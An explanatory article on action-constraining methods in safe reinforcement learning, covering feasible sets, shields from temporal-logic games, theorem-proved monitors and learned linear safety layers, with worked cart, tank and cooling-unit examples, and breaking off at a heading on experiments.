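# Action-constraining methods in safe reinforcement learning and how far they scale to high-dimensional control

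## What it means to constrain an agent's actions for safety

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to make decisions by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its environment responds with a new situation and a numerical reward, and over many repetitions the agent shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. The technique produced the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and engineers now apply it to driving, robotics and power grids. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and a random action on a real machine can wreck the equipment or hurt somebody nearby.

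Safe reinforcement learning tries to prevent this. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* sorts the field's techniques into three families: engineering the reward so that unsafe behaviour earns less, adding a second function that counts safety costs, and blocking unsafe actions at the moment of execution. Action-constraining methods are those that enforce safety on the executed action, whether by blocking, correcting or excluding unsafe actions. They can prevent violations from the first training step, but they require considerable knowledge of the system and have mostly been demonstrated on small ones. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) collects 47 works that guarantee safety during both training and operation. Their recurring test systems are pendulums, quadrotors (drones with four rotors), grid worlds and simulated cruise control. How far the approach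 scales to machines with dozens of joints is a harder question, which requires exact definitions.

### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually write the learning problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of:

- a state s, the list of numbers that suffices to predict what happens next;
- an action a, from a set A of available actions;
- a transition rule, which gives the next state f(s, a), or a probability for each possible next state where chance plays a part;
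- a reward r(s, a);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A policy π is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

A cart on a straight track is a good example because it can be solved by hand. Its state is its position p and speed v. Its action is an acceleration between −1 and 1, and its position must never exceed 1. The simplest test in *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same system, but with a limit on each side and a reward that peaks at positions 2 and −2. The highest rewards all lie beyond the limits, which makes the test hard but fair.

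### Limiting a total cost

A cost-constrained method leaves the reward alone and adds a cost c(s, a), for instance 1 for each step in violation and 0 otherwise. Training then tries to solve

maximise E[∑ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[∑ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

where d is a budget that the designer sets.

The constraint limits only the expected cost. If a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, a budget of 0.1 allows a crash in one episode out of ten on average. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object that this formulation tolerates rare catastrophes on individual runs as long as the average stays low. A budget of zero would rule these out in theory, because a nonnegative cost can average zero only if it is zero with probability one. But it would do little to prevent violations during training. An algorithm without a model of the system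 learns about the cost largely by incurring it, and the constraint describes the policy that training aims for but does not guarantee that the policies along the way are safe. In Oh and colleagues' car simulations, Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard cost-constrained algorithm, kept hitting walls and pillars while it learned, whereas a filter that simulated a safe stop before each action prevented all violations.

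Putting safety into the objective also means trading it off against task performance. Zhang and colleagues point out that a small penalty allows some violations, while a large one makes the policy overly conservative. But these methods have the advantage of needing no model of the system, and Krasowski and colleagues see high potential for them wherever an unsafe action does no major damage.

An action-constraining method does not allow even a limited amount of unsafe behavior. Usually, the policy proposes a nominal action, and a component between the policy and the machine passes it on if it is safe and replaces it if it is not. This component is a safety filter, though engineers tend to call it a shield when they compute it from a formal model and a logical rule. The filter needs a test for which actions are safe, and the most obvious test is wrong.

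### Why respecting the limit now is not enough

Checking only that the next state respects the limit can approve an action even when the agent can no longer avoid crossing the limit. Suppose the cart is at p = 0.8, moving at speed 0.8 towards the limit at p = 1, and the check runs every 0.1 time units. Even at full acceleration, the cart only reaches 0.885 by the next check, so the action passes. But with acceleration limited to 1, the cart needs a distance of v²/2 = 0.32 to stop, so it cannot stop before p = 1.12. Even if it brakes fully from p = 0.8, it crosses the limit about 0.31 time units later, still moving at 0.49.

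*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this difference between present and future safety as the root of safety-critical control. The difference grows with speed, as *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows by plotting, for several speeds, the region from which a simulated car can stay on a race track. The region shrinks inward from the track's edge as the car goes faster, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

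Two sets of states therefore need separate names. The constraint set C contains the states that respect every limit at this moment. The feasible set F contains the states from which the system can go on respecting them:

F = {s : some sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … keeps s and every later state in C}.

For the cart, F consists of the states with p ≤ 1 and, when the cart is moving towards the limit, p + v²/2 ≤ 1. At p = 0.8, the highest feasible speed towards the limit is √0.4, or about 0.63. Other authors call F the maximal safe set, the viability kernel or, in game theory, the winning region.

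Zhang and colleagues instead define F using a harm function h(s), which is positive when s violates the constraint. They let V(s) be the lowest peak of h that any policy can achieve from s onwards, and define F = {s : V(s) ≤ 0}. With h = p − 1, the doomed cart has V = 0.12. When a violation is unavoidable, V also measures how severe it must be at minimum.

The safe action set follows directly:

Safe(s) = {a ∈ A : f(s, a) ∈ F}.

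When transitions are stochastic, Oh and colleagues require every possible next state to lie in F. Checking one step ahead covers the whole future, because whether a state belongs to F already depends on what can happen after it.

At the same position but a speed of 0.6, the cart is feasible again, since it can stop at 0.98. An acceleration a held for 0.1 time units takes it to position 0.86 + 0.005a and speed 0.6 + 0.1a. Putting these into p + v²/2 ≤ 1 and solving for a gives a ≤ −0.648, so Safe(s) is the interval from −1 to −0.648, which contains only hard braking.

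### Replacement, projection and masking

Suppose the policy proposes a = 0.5 in that state. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways of dealing with it.

Action replacement executes

a if a ∈ Safe(s), and ψ(s) otherwise,

where ψ(s) is some safe action that need not resemble a. It can be a random draw from Safe(s), or the output of a backup controller, a controller that is known or trained to keep the system safe. For the cart, full braking will do, and the executed action is −1.

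Action projection executes the nearest safe action,

argmin over b ∈ Safe(s) of ‖b − a‖,

which here is −0.648. That sounds gentler, and for one step it is. It also leaves the cart exactly on the edge of F, where full braking is the only safe action until the cart has stopped. Control barrier functions soften this by limiting how fast the state may approach the edge. Projection needs a meaningful distance between actions as well, and on a short list such as "turn left, turn right, brake" there may not be one.

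Action masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. With a finite list of actions, the masked policy is

πₘ(a | s) = π(a | s) / ∑ π(b | s) for a ∈ Safe(s), and 0 for all other actions,

with the sum running over b ∈ Safe(s). If the cart could choose among −1, −0.75, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the policy gave each a probability of 0.2, masking would raise −1 and −0.75 to 0.5 each and set the rest to zero.

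Masking requires more of the safety test than replacement does. Replacement can work if the test checks the proposed action and one safe alternative is available. Masking requires the test to identify a large part of Safe(s) in every state, and Krasowski and colleagues warn that an agent cannot learn properly if the test can efficiently verify only one or a few actions.

### The proof that safe actions keep a system safe

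The central guarantee is for systems without randomness. If s₀ ∈ F and the executed action aₖ belongs to Safe(sₖ) at every step k, then no state ever violates a limit.

A feasible state always has a safe action. If s ∈ F, some sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … keeps every state in C. Starting from f(s, a₀), the remaining actions a₁, a₂, … still keep every state in C, so f(s, a₀) is also in F. Therefore a₀ ∈ Safe(s) by definition.

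We can show by induction that every state the agent reaches lies in F. The starting state s₀ is in F by assumption. If sₖ is in F, then Safe(sₖ) is not empty, the method executes an action aₖ from that set, and the next state sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, aₖ) is in F by the definition of Safe. Since F is part of C, every state the agent reaches is within the limits.

This argument does not depend on the reward, the policy or the learning algorithm. It holds for a network with random weights as well as a trained one, so action-constraining methods can be safe during training. Oh and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal in the filtered environment, and keeps running through the same filter afterwards, earns as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never violates a limit. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action would take the system out of F. Hsu and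 colleagues note that nobody can compute such a filter for most robots of practical interest.

In practice, designers replace F with a smaller set Ω inside C and restrict the agent to actions that lead back into Ω. The induction still holds provided every state in Ω has at least one such action, a property that control engineers call control invariance. The resulting test never accepts an unsafe action, though it may reject a safe one. Finding some such Ω is easy, because a robot at rest in a static room can stay at rest forever. But a robot restricted to that Ω would never do anything, and Hsu and colleagues point out that it would not satisfy customers. We therefore can't judge much of a method's worth from a safety proof without also knowing how large its Ω is.

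### What the proof takes for granted

The model has to cover what the real system does. If worn brakes decelerate the cart at 0.8 instead of the modelled 1, a cart at p = 0.8 and v = 0.6 needs a distance of 0.225 to stop and ends up at 1.025. Krasowski and colleagues require a conformant model, one whose predictions include every safety-relevant behaviour of the real system. Such a model may be much simpler than the system. A common way to build one is to add a bounded disturbance and require each action to be safe for every disturbance within the bound.

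The agent also needs an accurate reading of its state. A cart that reads its speed as 0.6 when it is actually 0.65 cannot stop before position 1.011. Hsu and colleagues describe handling uncertain sensing by tracking every state that fits the measurements and guarding against each one. For instance, a robot in an unmapped building must move slowly enough to stop within the space it has already seen to be free.

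There must also be a safe action at every step. The proof guarantees one while the system stays in F, but a system can start outside F, or a push stronger than any in the model can move it out. The cart at speed 0.8, for example, has no safe action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that no shield exists in such cases and that the practical answer is to lower the safety requirements if possible. Zhang and colleagues observe that projection has no solution either. They train their filter to move towards the action with the least predicted peak harm, which for the cart means full braking and an overshoot of 0.12.

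A smaller problem arises in discrete time, where the proof covers only the moments at which the controller acts. Hsu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both warn about this. Suppose a cart at p = 0.95 with speed 0.6 brakes fully until the next check, 1.2 time units later. Halfway through, it is past the limit at 1.13, but by the next check it is back at 0.95 and moving away from the limit.

### Hard, probabilistic and empirical claims

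Papers use the word "safe" for claims of quite different strength.

A hard claim is that no violation will occur under any disturbance within a stated bound. Such a guarantee rules out a particular class of failure only under specified operating conditions, so Hsu and colleagues regard the objection that absolute safety is impossible as a misreading.

A probabilistic claim puts a number on the remaining risk, for example

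P(sₖ ∈ C for every k) ≥ 1 − δ.

It matters a lot whether δ applies to the whole run or to each step. A failure probability of 0.001 per step gives a 63% chance of at least one failure over 1,000 independent steps. If the run has no end, any constant nonzero risk per step eventually leads to a failure, so designers often settle for a finite horizon, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery. Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic claims adequate for a robot vacuum cleaner but worrying for a car, where rare events are often the ones that matter.

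An empirical claim is based on test results, usually the safety rate, which is the share of episodes without any violation. Zhang and colleagues report a rate of 99.95% for a simulated walking humanoid over 4,096 runs, or about two failures, and state that their learned filter has no formal guarantee. The rate depends on the test conditions. When each episode began with a push, the same method scored 85.45%.

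### Four things that "dimension" can mean

Claims about scaling to "high-dimensional" systems are ambiguous because the term can refer to at least four counts, which can differ widely for a single machine.

One measure of a control problem's dimension is the number of observations, the values that the policy receives as input. This number can overstate the dimension because observations can repeat one another. For example, a ring of 64 distance readings around a robot mostly restates where the robot is relative to the same few objects. The simulated car that Oh and colleagues used supplies more than 40 observations, while exact methods for computing feasible sets can handle only about six state variables, but some of those observations may be redundant.

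The number of state variables that matter for safety limits those exact methods. Whether a car hits a fixed wall depends on little more than its two position coordinates, heading, speed and rate of turn, which are the five variables of Wang and colleagues' race car. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends dropping whatever is irrelevant to safety, such as the air temperature or a drone's delivery address. A moving obstacle adds variables for its own position and speed.

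Action dimensions are counted separately from state dimensions. The simulated car has two action dimensions, one for each driven wheel. The humanoid of Zhang and colleagues has 29 degrees of freedom, one for each joint that can move independently, and its policy sets a target for every one of them at each step. The number of action dimensions determines how hard it is to search for the nearest safe action. The difficulty of finding F depends more on the number of state dimensions, and a full rigid-body description of the same humanoid takes about 70 numbers: a position and a speed for each joint, plus the location, orientation and motion of the trunk.

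The number of simultaneous constraints gets the least attention. Two constraints can each allow many actions while no action satisfies both. The cart at p = 0.8 and speed 0.6 must brake at 0.648 or harder; if a second cart follows so closely that braking harder than 0.3 would cause a collision from behind, no available action satisfies both constraints. Zhang and colleagues require all 31 rigid parts of their humanoid to stay out of a protected region, and they combine these requirements into one by defining h(s) as the deepest penetration of any part. The filter then checks a single number, but one action of 29 joint targets must still keep every part clear at once.

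## Shields built from logical rules over finite states and actions

If a system has finitely many states and actions, a computer can find its feasible set exactly by working backwards from the states that break a rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses this method to build a component that blocks unsafe actions while an agent learns.

"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" uses a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres as its running example. Each second, the agent opens or closes an inlet valve. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litres flow out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent has to learn to save energy without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on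 the water level, but the shield can ignore energy because it only enforces the rules for the water level and the valve.

### From a rule to a game

The designer first writes the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". Most of the tank's rule reads

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed)),

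and a mirror-image condition covers opening the valve. The method accepts only safety rules, which means that every violation must show itself after finitely many steps. "The tank never overflows" qualifies. "The tank is full at some point" does not, because however long the tank has stayed half empty, it might still fill up later.

A standard algorithm turns the rule into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads each step and stores just enough information to detect a violation. For the valve, it stores the current setting and how long the valve has been there.

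The designer also supplies a second automaton, the abstraction, which is a coarse finite model of the environment. It must include everything the real tank can do and may include more, but it doesn't need probabilities.

Combining the two automata gives a game between the agent and the environment. Each game state pairs a state of the rule automaton with a state of the abstraction, and the tank's game has 602 states. The agent picks a valve setting, the environment picks any level change the abstraction permits, and the agent wins if no violation ever occurs. The agent also wins by definition if the real environment does something the abstraction excludes, so the guarantee covers only environments that fit the abstraction.

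The solver starts with D₀, the set of states that violate the rule, and repeatedly adds the states from which the environment can force the play into the set:

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ {g : for every action a, some reply of the environment leads from g into Dₖ}.

When the set stops growing, the remaining states form the winning region W. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the running time as linear in the size of the game graph. The allowed actions in state g are then

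Allowed(g) = {a : every reply of the environment to a leads from g into W}.

For the 100-litre tank, the resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds and could add 6 litres, so opening it at 94 litres could bring the tank to its limit.

### A tank small enough to solve by hand

Suppose a smaller tank must stay between 1 and 5 litres, and a new valve setting has to last two seconds. In one second, an open valve raises the level by 0, 1 or 2 litres, and a closed valve lowers it by 0 or 1. The rule automaton needs four memory states to record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it switched in the last second. Combining these with the five levels gives 20 game states, plus a failure state.

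The first round of the backward search finds three lost states. A valve that has just opened at 4 or 5 litres must stay open for another second and may overflow the tank, and a valve that has just closed at 1 litre may run it dry. The second round adds nothing, because each of the other 17 states has at least one action that avoids those three whatever the level does. The allowed actions are:

| Valve so far | 1 litre | 2 litres | 3 litres | 4 litres | 5 litres |
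|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, free to switch | open | open | open or close | close | close |
| Just opened | open | open | open | lost | lost |
| Closed, free to switch | open | close | close | close | close |
| Just closed | lost | close | close | close | close |

When the level is 2 litres and the valve is closed, opening it breaks no rule in the next second, because the level can rise to at most 4 litres. But the valve must then stay open for another second, and the level may reach 6. The shield therefore blocks the action two steps before an overflow could happen.

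If the upper limit is 4 litres instead of 5, the set of lost states grows each round until it includes all 16. The environment can then always force a violation, so no shield exists. Logicians call such a rule unrealizable, and it would be hard to spot the problem here just by reading the rule.

### Before or after the agent's choice

Alshiekh and colleagues' preemptive shield is a form of action masking, with Allowed(g) as the safe action set. An agent whose policy gives probabilities rescales them over this set. An agent that uses Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action, takes the allowed action with the highest estimate. The agent generally needs to see g as well as s. For example, in the small tank at 3 litres, the agent may close an open valve only if the valve has been open for long enough.

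The post-posed shield is a form of action replacement. It works even with a trained policy that can't be modified, but an agent that is still learning needs a way to score an action that it proposed and never executed. The agent can assign that action either a penalty or the reward that the substitute earned. In either case, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the reward to the action that the shield chose.

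In the ranked variant, the agent submits several actions in order of preference and the shield executes the first allowed one. The shield picks its own action only if it rejects the whole list. The agent can learn from the rejected actions as well as the executed one, so a list of three allows up to four updates per step.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, relative to the abstraction, their shield blocks no more than it has to. For every blocked action, there is an environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, where the action risks a violation that nothing can prevent afterwards. However, a coarse abstraction includes behaviour that the real system never shows, and the shield will block actions because of it.

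### Allowing a small risk

Treating the environment as an opponent can rule out nearly everything. A drone in gusty wind may have no action that is safe against every possible gust. Probabilistic shields replace the opponent with known transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). Let pₖ(s) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps. It is 1 for unsafe states. For all others p₀(s) = 0 and

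pₖ(s) = min over a of ∑ P(s′ | s, a) pₖ₋₁(s′).

With a horizon of h steps and a risk threshold ε, the shield allows action a if ∑ P(s′ | s, a) pₕ₋₁(s′) ≤ ε.

This rule applies the threshold ε to each step separately. If ε is 0.1, an agent that takes an action with a 10% risk four times in a row has a 34% chance of a violation. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this problem. A shield could instead track the accumulated risk, but such shields are hard to compute and tend to be overcautious.

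The same article reports a test on a grid where a drone delivers packages between buildings and the wind has a 5% chance of pushing it off course in each cell. With a horizon of 20 steps, a threshold of 0 forced the drone to fly around a building, while thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 let it pass between the buildings at a slightly greater distance from the walls. The agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded agent and the agent with a threshold of 0.

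Grids remain a common test bed. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a toolkit that computes the risk of every state-action pair and passes the result to the agent as a mask. The paper demonstrates it on a slippery cliff above lava, with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and on a grid with a pursuer. When the probabilities are unknown in advance, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates them from the agent's experience and keeps updating the shield. The agent must then sometimes act outside the currently allowed set to collect data, which reduces some of the safety the shield was meant to provide.

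### The original experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on an ordinary desktop computer. Computing a shield took 2 seconds for a 9×9 grid with walls and bombs, 0.6 seconds for a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent, 2 seconds for a simulated car and less than a second for the water tank.

The grid robots had four moves. Only the unshielded robots incurred penalties for violations. In the larger grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the best route. The car had eight possible headings and drove around a block in a 480×480-pixel area. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

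The fourth test was the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine collects divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent saw the full screen image, but the shield needed only the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers, which it read directly from the simulator. The shield prevented all violations and left the agent's score about the same. This shows that the size of the agent's input need not limit a shield. The limit depends on the number of quantities in the rule and the abstraction, which was small in all four tests.

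### Proofs instead of tables

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) avoided the finite state table by proving a formula about the system's equations of motion. Their example is adaptive cruise control, where one car follows another without hitting it. The model has two state variables: the gap r between the cars and their relative speed v, which is negative when the gap is shrinking. Every T seconds, the agent picks one of three relative accelerations: A to widen the gap, −B to close it, or 0.

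Each action comes with a condition. Widening the gap is always permissible, and 0 is permissible only if v = 0. Closing the gap requires

r + vT − BT²/2 ≥ (v − BT)²/(2A).

The left side is the gap at the next decision, and the right side is the distance needed to cancel the closing speed at that moment. For example, with A = B = 2 m/s², T = 1 s and a current closing speed of 4 m/s, the follower may close in further only if the gap is at least 14 metres.

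Engineers can use KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that checks every step of a proof, to prove that a controller obeying these conditions never causes a collision. The proof covers every real value of r and v, so engineers don't have to divide the values into cells. A tool then extracts two run-time checks. The controller monitor tests each action against its condition. The model monitor compares the measured motion with the equations, and if they disagree, the proof no longer applies and the agent may try any action.

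Fulton and Platzer trained agents with and without the monitors and tested both policies from 12,848 starting states. After 100,000 training steps, the monitored policy crashed from none of them and the ordinary policy from 10,492. But the monitored policy followed the lead car properly from only 473 starts (3.7%) and fell behind from the other 12,375. Fulton and Platzer write that the monitored agent fell behind less often, but their table lists only 2,284 such cases for the ordinary agent. These counts favour the ordinary agent unfairly, because it usually crashed before it could fall behind. Among starts without a crash, both agents fell behind in about 96 to 97% of cases. The monitors clearly prevented crashes, but this experiment gives little evidence that they helped the agent learn to drive well.

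In a second test, the simulator shifted the gap by two units with 5% probability, a shift the model did not account for. The monitored policies then crashed from three to seven starts, while the ordinary policies crashed from more than 10,500.

### Where the methods need finiteness

Alshiekh and colleagues' method relies on finite sets in two places. During construction of the game, the solver goes through every game state and tries every action against every reply. At run time, masking requires checking every action in the current state. Fulton and Platzer's proof allows infinitely many states but still requires finitely many actions. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes their controller as a list of conditions P₁ to Pₙ, one for each of n discrete actions.

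According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current methods can handle billions of states. Describing the humanoid with 29 joints takes about 70 numbers. Dividing each number into two ranges, which is far too coarse to be useful, already gives 2⁷⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²¹, states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) speeds up the computation by splitting a problem into connected parts and solving them in parallel, but concludes that shielding still needs to scale better with problem size.

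The actions are a separate obstacle. A widely used simulated humanoid has 17 action dimensions, one torque for each. If a designer cuts each dimension into 7 bins, the number of joint actions is

7¹⁷ ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁴.

At a million checks a second, computing the mask for a single state would take about seven years, and storing it at one bit per action would take 29 terabytes. Using three bins per dimension would cut the time to about two minutes, which is still too slow for a robot that must act many times a second.

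Learning algorithms get around this number by choosing each dimension separately. The policy becomes a product,

π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) × π₂(a₂ | s) × … × π₁₇(a₁₇ | s),

and the network outputs 17 × 7 = 119 probabilities instead of 2.3 × 10¹⁴. But the safety check can't be split up in the same way, because whether a torque at one joint is safe depends on the torques at the others.

For example, a robot with two driven wheels may have to travel down a corridor so narrow that any turn scrapes the wall. Each wheel can run at slow, medium or fast speed, and only the three combinations with equal speeds are safe. If each wheel has its own mask, allowing every safe combination means allowing all three speeds on both wheels, which also allows six unsafe combinations. To exclude every unsafe combination, the masks must restrict both wheels to the same single speed, which rules out two of the three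 safe combinations.

Choosing the action one dimension at a time, with a new mask after each choice, does not solve the problem either. Before approving a torque for the first joint, the shield must determine whether that torque is safe in combination with at least one of the 7¹⁶ settings of the other joints.

Action replacement checks only the nominal action at run time rather than every action. It still needs a safe substitute for every state, which Alshiekh and colleagues' method takes from the same solved game. The number of actions therefore rules out enumerating them, but a formula could still determine the safety of many actions at once.

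### Logical shields for continuous spaces

One way to obtain such formulas is to group infinitely many values into finitely many cases. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two integers, x chosen by the environment and y by the agent. Whenever x < 2, the next y must be greater than 1, and whenever x ≥ 2, y must be less than x. Only three cases matter for this rule, x < 2, x = 2 and x > 2. A solver can replace the numerical conditions with true-or-false variables, add a formula that records which combinations are possible, and then solve an ordinary finite game.

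In this example the environment plays x = 1 and then x = 2, and the agent loses because it needs an integer strictly between 1 and 2. Rodríguez and colleagues write that shields for such rules are usually unrealizable. Their method searches for short sequences of moves like this one, with which the environment wins, so that the designer can see what is wrong with the rule.

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied this approach to robots with continuous states and actions. They call a shield proper if, for every observation and every state of the shield's memory, some action satisfies all the requirements. A solver checks this before deployment. At run time, a second solver searches for the allowed action closest to the nominal one. If it runs out of time, the shield uses any allowed action.

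Three assumptions replace the finite lists of states and actions. First, the designer must know the part of the dynamics that matters for safety, and that part must be deterministic. Second, rules about past behaviour must refer to finitely many regions of space. Third, those rules must look back over a limited number of steps. The shield can then calculate the safety-relevant part of the next state from the current state and action, and the check is guaranteed to finish.

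The main test used a simulated robot navigating among unknown obstacles, with 30 observations, 23 of them distance readings, and two action dimensions. One rule prevented collisions, and another kept the robot from getting stuck by forbidding it to repeat an action in the same place. The robot in this model has no momentum, since each action turns it by some angle and moves it by some distance. It can therefore avoid a collision by standing still, unlike the cart that cannot brake in time. The rule against repetition is the main reason the robot can run out of allowed actions. In one configuration, the robot always had an allowed action during 500 test episodes, but the solver showed that states without one were possible.

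The collision rule lowered a well-trained agent's collision rate from 3% to zero and left its success rate at 87%. With the repetition rule and the search for the closest action, success rose to 92%. An agent without access to the distance readings collided in 78% of its episodes. The full shield reduced this to 1% and raised the agent's success rate from 22% to 69%. Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles that fell between the distance sensors. In a second environment, where four agents had to cross paths without getting too close, the shield eliminated collisions.

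These results show that a logical shield can handle continuous actions, but only for two action dimensions and very simple motion. Kim and colleagues report that their method cannot yet compute a safe alternative in real time. They also note that the check may be too strict, because it requires an allowed action even in states that a shielded robot can never reach.

Later work makes different assumptions. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) represents a continuous state space by a lattice of points and requires a starting set that the system leaves with probability at most ε per step. With ten points per dimension, such a lattice would have a million points in six dimensions and 10⁷⁰ in seventy. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a finite abstraction with an adversarial environment and proves that a shield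 is realizable if its allowed choices always lead to states that also have allowed choices.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the theorem-proving approach to continuous actions and partly unknown systems. In one example, a train must stop before a fixed point on the track. The agent can command any acceleration u between −B and A, but the train accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. An expert proves once that the train is safe for any valid bounds on θ and φ. The shield then checks the proposed u against a single inequality, without having to list the possible actions, and brakes if the inequality fails.

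The shield tightens the bounds as noisy measurements come in. At 20 m/s, a train with a guaranteed braking rate of 0.7 m/s² needs 286 metres to stop. If measurements raise the guaranteed rate to 0.93 m/s², it needs only 215 metres and can brake later. Each update uses part of a total failure budget ε, and the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε if the equations and noise assumptions are correct. The agent chooses which measurements to use without seeing their values, because it could otherwise pick the ones that happen to justify looser limits.

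Here the expert's proof replaces the enumeration used in a finite game. For a train, the key formula is the braking distance v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b is the guaranteed braking rate. A walking robot would need an equally explicit condition specifying which joint commands leave it able to stay upright, and the proof would have to cover every way its feet can touch the ground.

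## The linear safety layer of Dalal and colleagues

An expert can write down the formula that separates a train's safe accelerations from its unsafe ones. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, instead trained a neural network to supply such a formula from recorded data. Their safety layer is a form of action projection that handles infinitely many actions with a few multiplications and additions. They had industrial machines in mind, such as the cooling units of data centres, where temperatures and pressures must stay below fixed limits. Operators of such machines often have logs of past operation, but no mathematical description of how people and software chose the logged actions.

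### A learned prediction for each constraint

Let c(s) be a measured quantity, such as a temperature, that must not exceed a limit L. The method predicts its next value as

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a,

where g(s) has one entry per action dimension, and g·a means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Each entry is the amount by which the measurement rises per unit of that action. A neural network computes g from the state, so these sensitivities can vary from state to state in complicated ways. Within one state, however, the prediction is a straight-line function of the action. Each constraint has its own network.

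Training requires only records of a state, an action and the state that followed. It minimises the squared prediction error

∑ (c(s′) − c(s) − g(s)·a)².

Dalal and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and a single layer of 10 hidden units was enough. They trained it before reinforcement learning began and found no benefit in continuing to train it afterwards.

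### The nearest safe action

If the predicted value is at most L, the nominal action stands. Otherwise, the layer needs the closest action whose prediction equals L. The prediction falls fastest in the direction −g, so that action has the form a* = a − λg. Putting this into c + g·a* = L and solving for λ gives

λ = max(0, (c + g·a − L) / (g·g)).

The number λ is called the multiplier, and it is zero when the nominal action is already safe.

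Suppose a cooling unit has a pump and a valve, and the policy proposes a = (0.8, 0.2). The pressure is c = 0.3, its limit is 1, and g = (1, 0.5). The predicted pressure is 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.2, which is 0.2 too high. Since g·g = 1.25, the multiplier is 0.2/1.25 = 0.16, and the corrected action is

a* = (0.8 − 0.16, 0.2 − 0.08) = (0.64, 0.12).

This brings the predicted pressure to exactly 1. The pump has twice the valve's effect on the pressure, so it takes twice the reduction.

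The example can also include a temperature of 0.85 that must fall to 0.7 or below. Only the valve affects it, with g = (0, −1). The original action would have brought the temperature to 0.65. But the layer closes the valve a little to keep the pressure within its limit, so the temperature falls only to 0.73, which is above the limit.

The formula does not account for this because it computes each multiplier from the original action, which satisfied the temperature limit. Correcting for temperature next would open the valve to 0.15 and raise the pressure to 1.015. The nearest action that satisfies both limits is (0.625, 0.15), which is 0.182 from the original action, only slightly farther than the faulty correction at 0.179.

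### Handling several constraints

Dalal and colleagues prove that their formula is exact if at most one constraint is active, meaning that no more than one limit forces a change to the action. They argue that this assumption is reasonable for an object avoiding walls, because one wall is usually the closest, and they saw no problems near corners. They also suggest merging two constraints by predicting the smaller of two distances, which worked about as well in their simplest task.

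In general, finding the nearest action under several linear constraints is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (2021) solves the full program for several agents at once. If no action satisfies every constraint, it loosens the constraints and adds a penalty for doing so.

In *CALOS*, Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026) solve such a program exactly for a simulated quadrotor. They place five linear constraints on three torques. Four limit the drone's tilt, and one makes it settle down. At most three independent constraints can be active at once, so there are 1 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 26 combinations to check. The method solves the program for each combination and keeps the valid action closest to the original.

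This enumeration would be impractical for the humanoid with 29 joints and 31 body parts to keep clear of a protected region. One constraint per body part would give about 2.1 billion combinations. General quadratic-program solvers avoid listing them, so the single-constraint assumption is the easiest of the method's assumptions to drop.

*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) replaces the linear constraint with a quadratic one, so the safe actions form an ellipsoid. A chain of network blocks approximates the nearest safe action, with a bound on the error for any number of blocks. The paper tests the layer on a drone policy that steers by laser distance readings.

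### The Ball and Spaceship experiments

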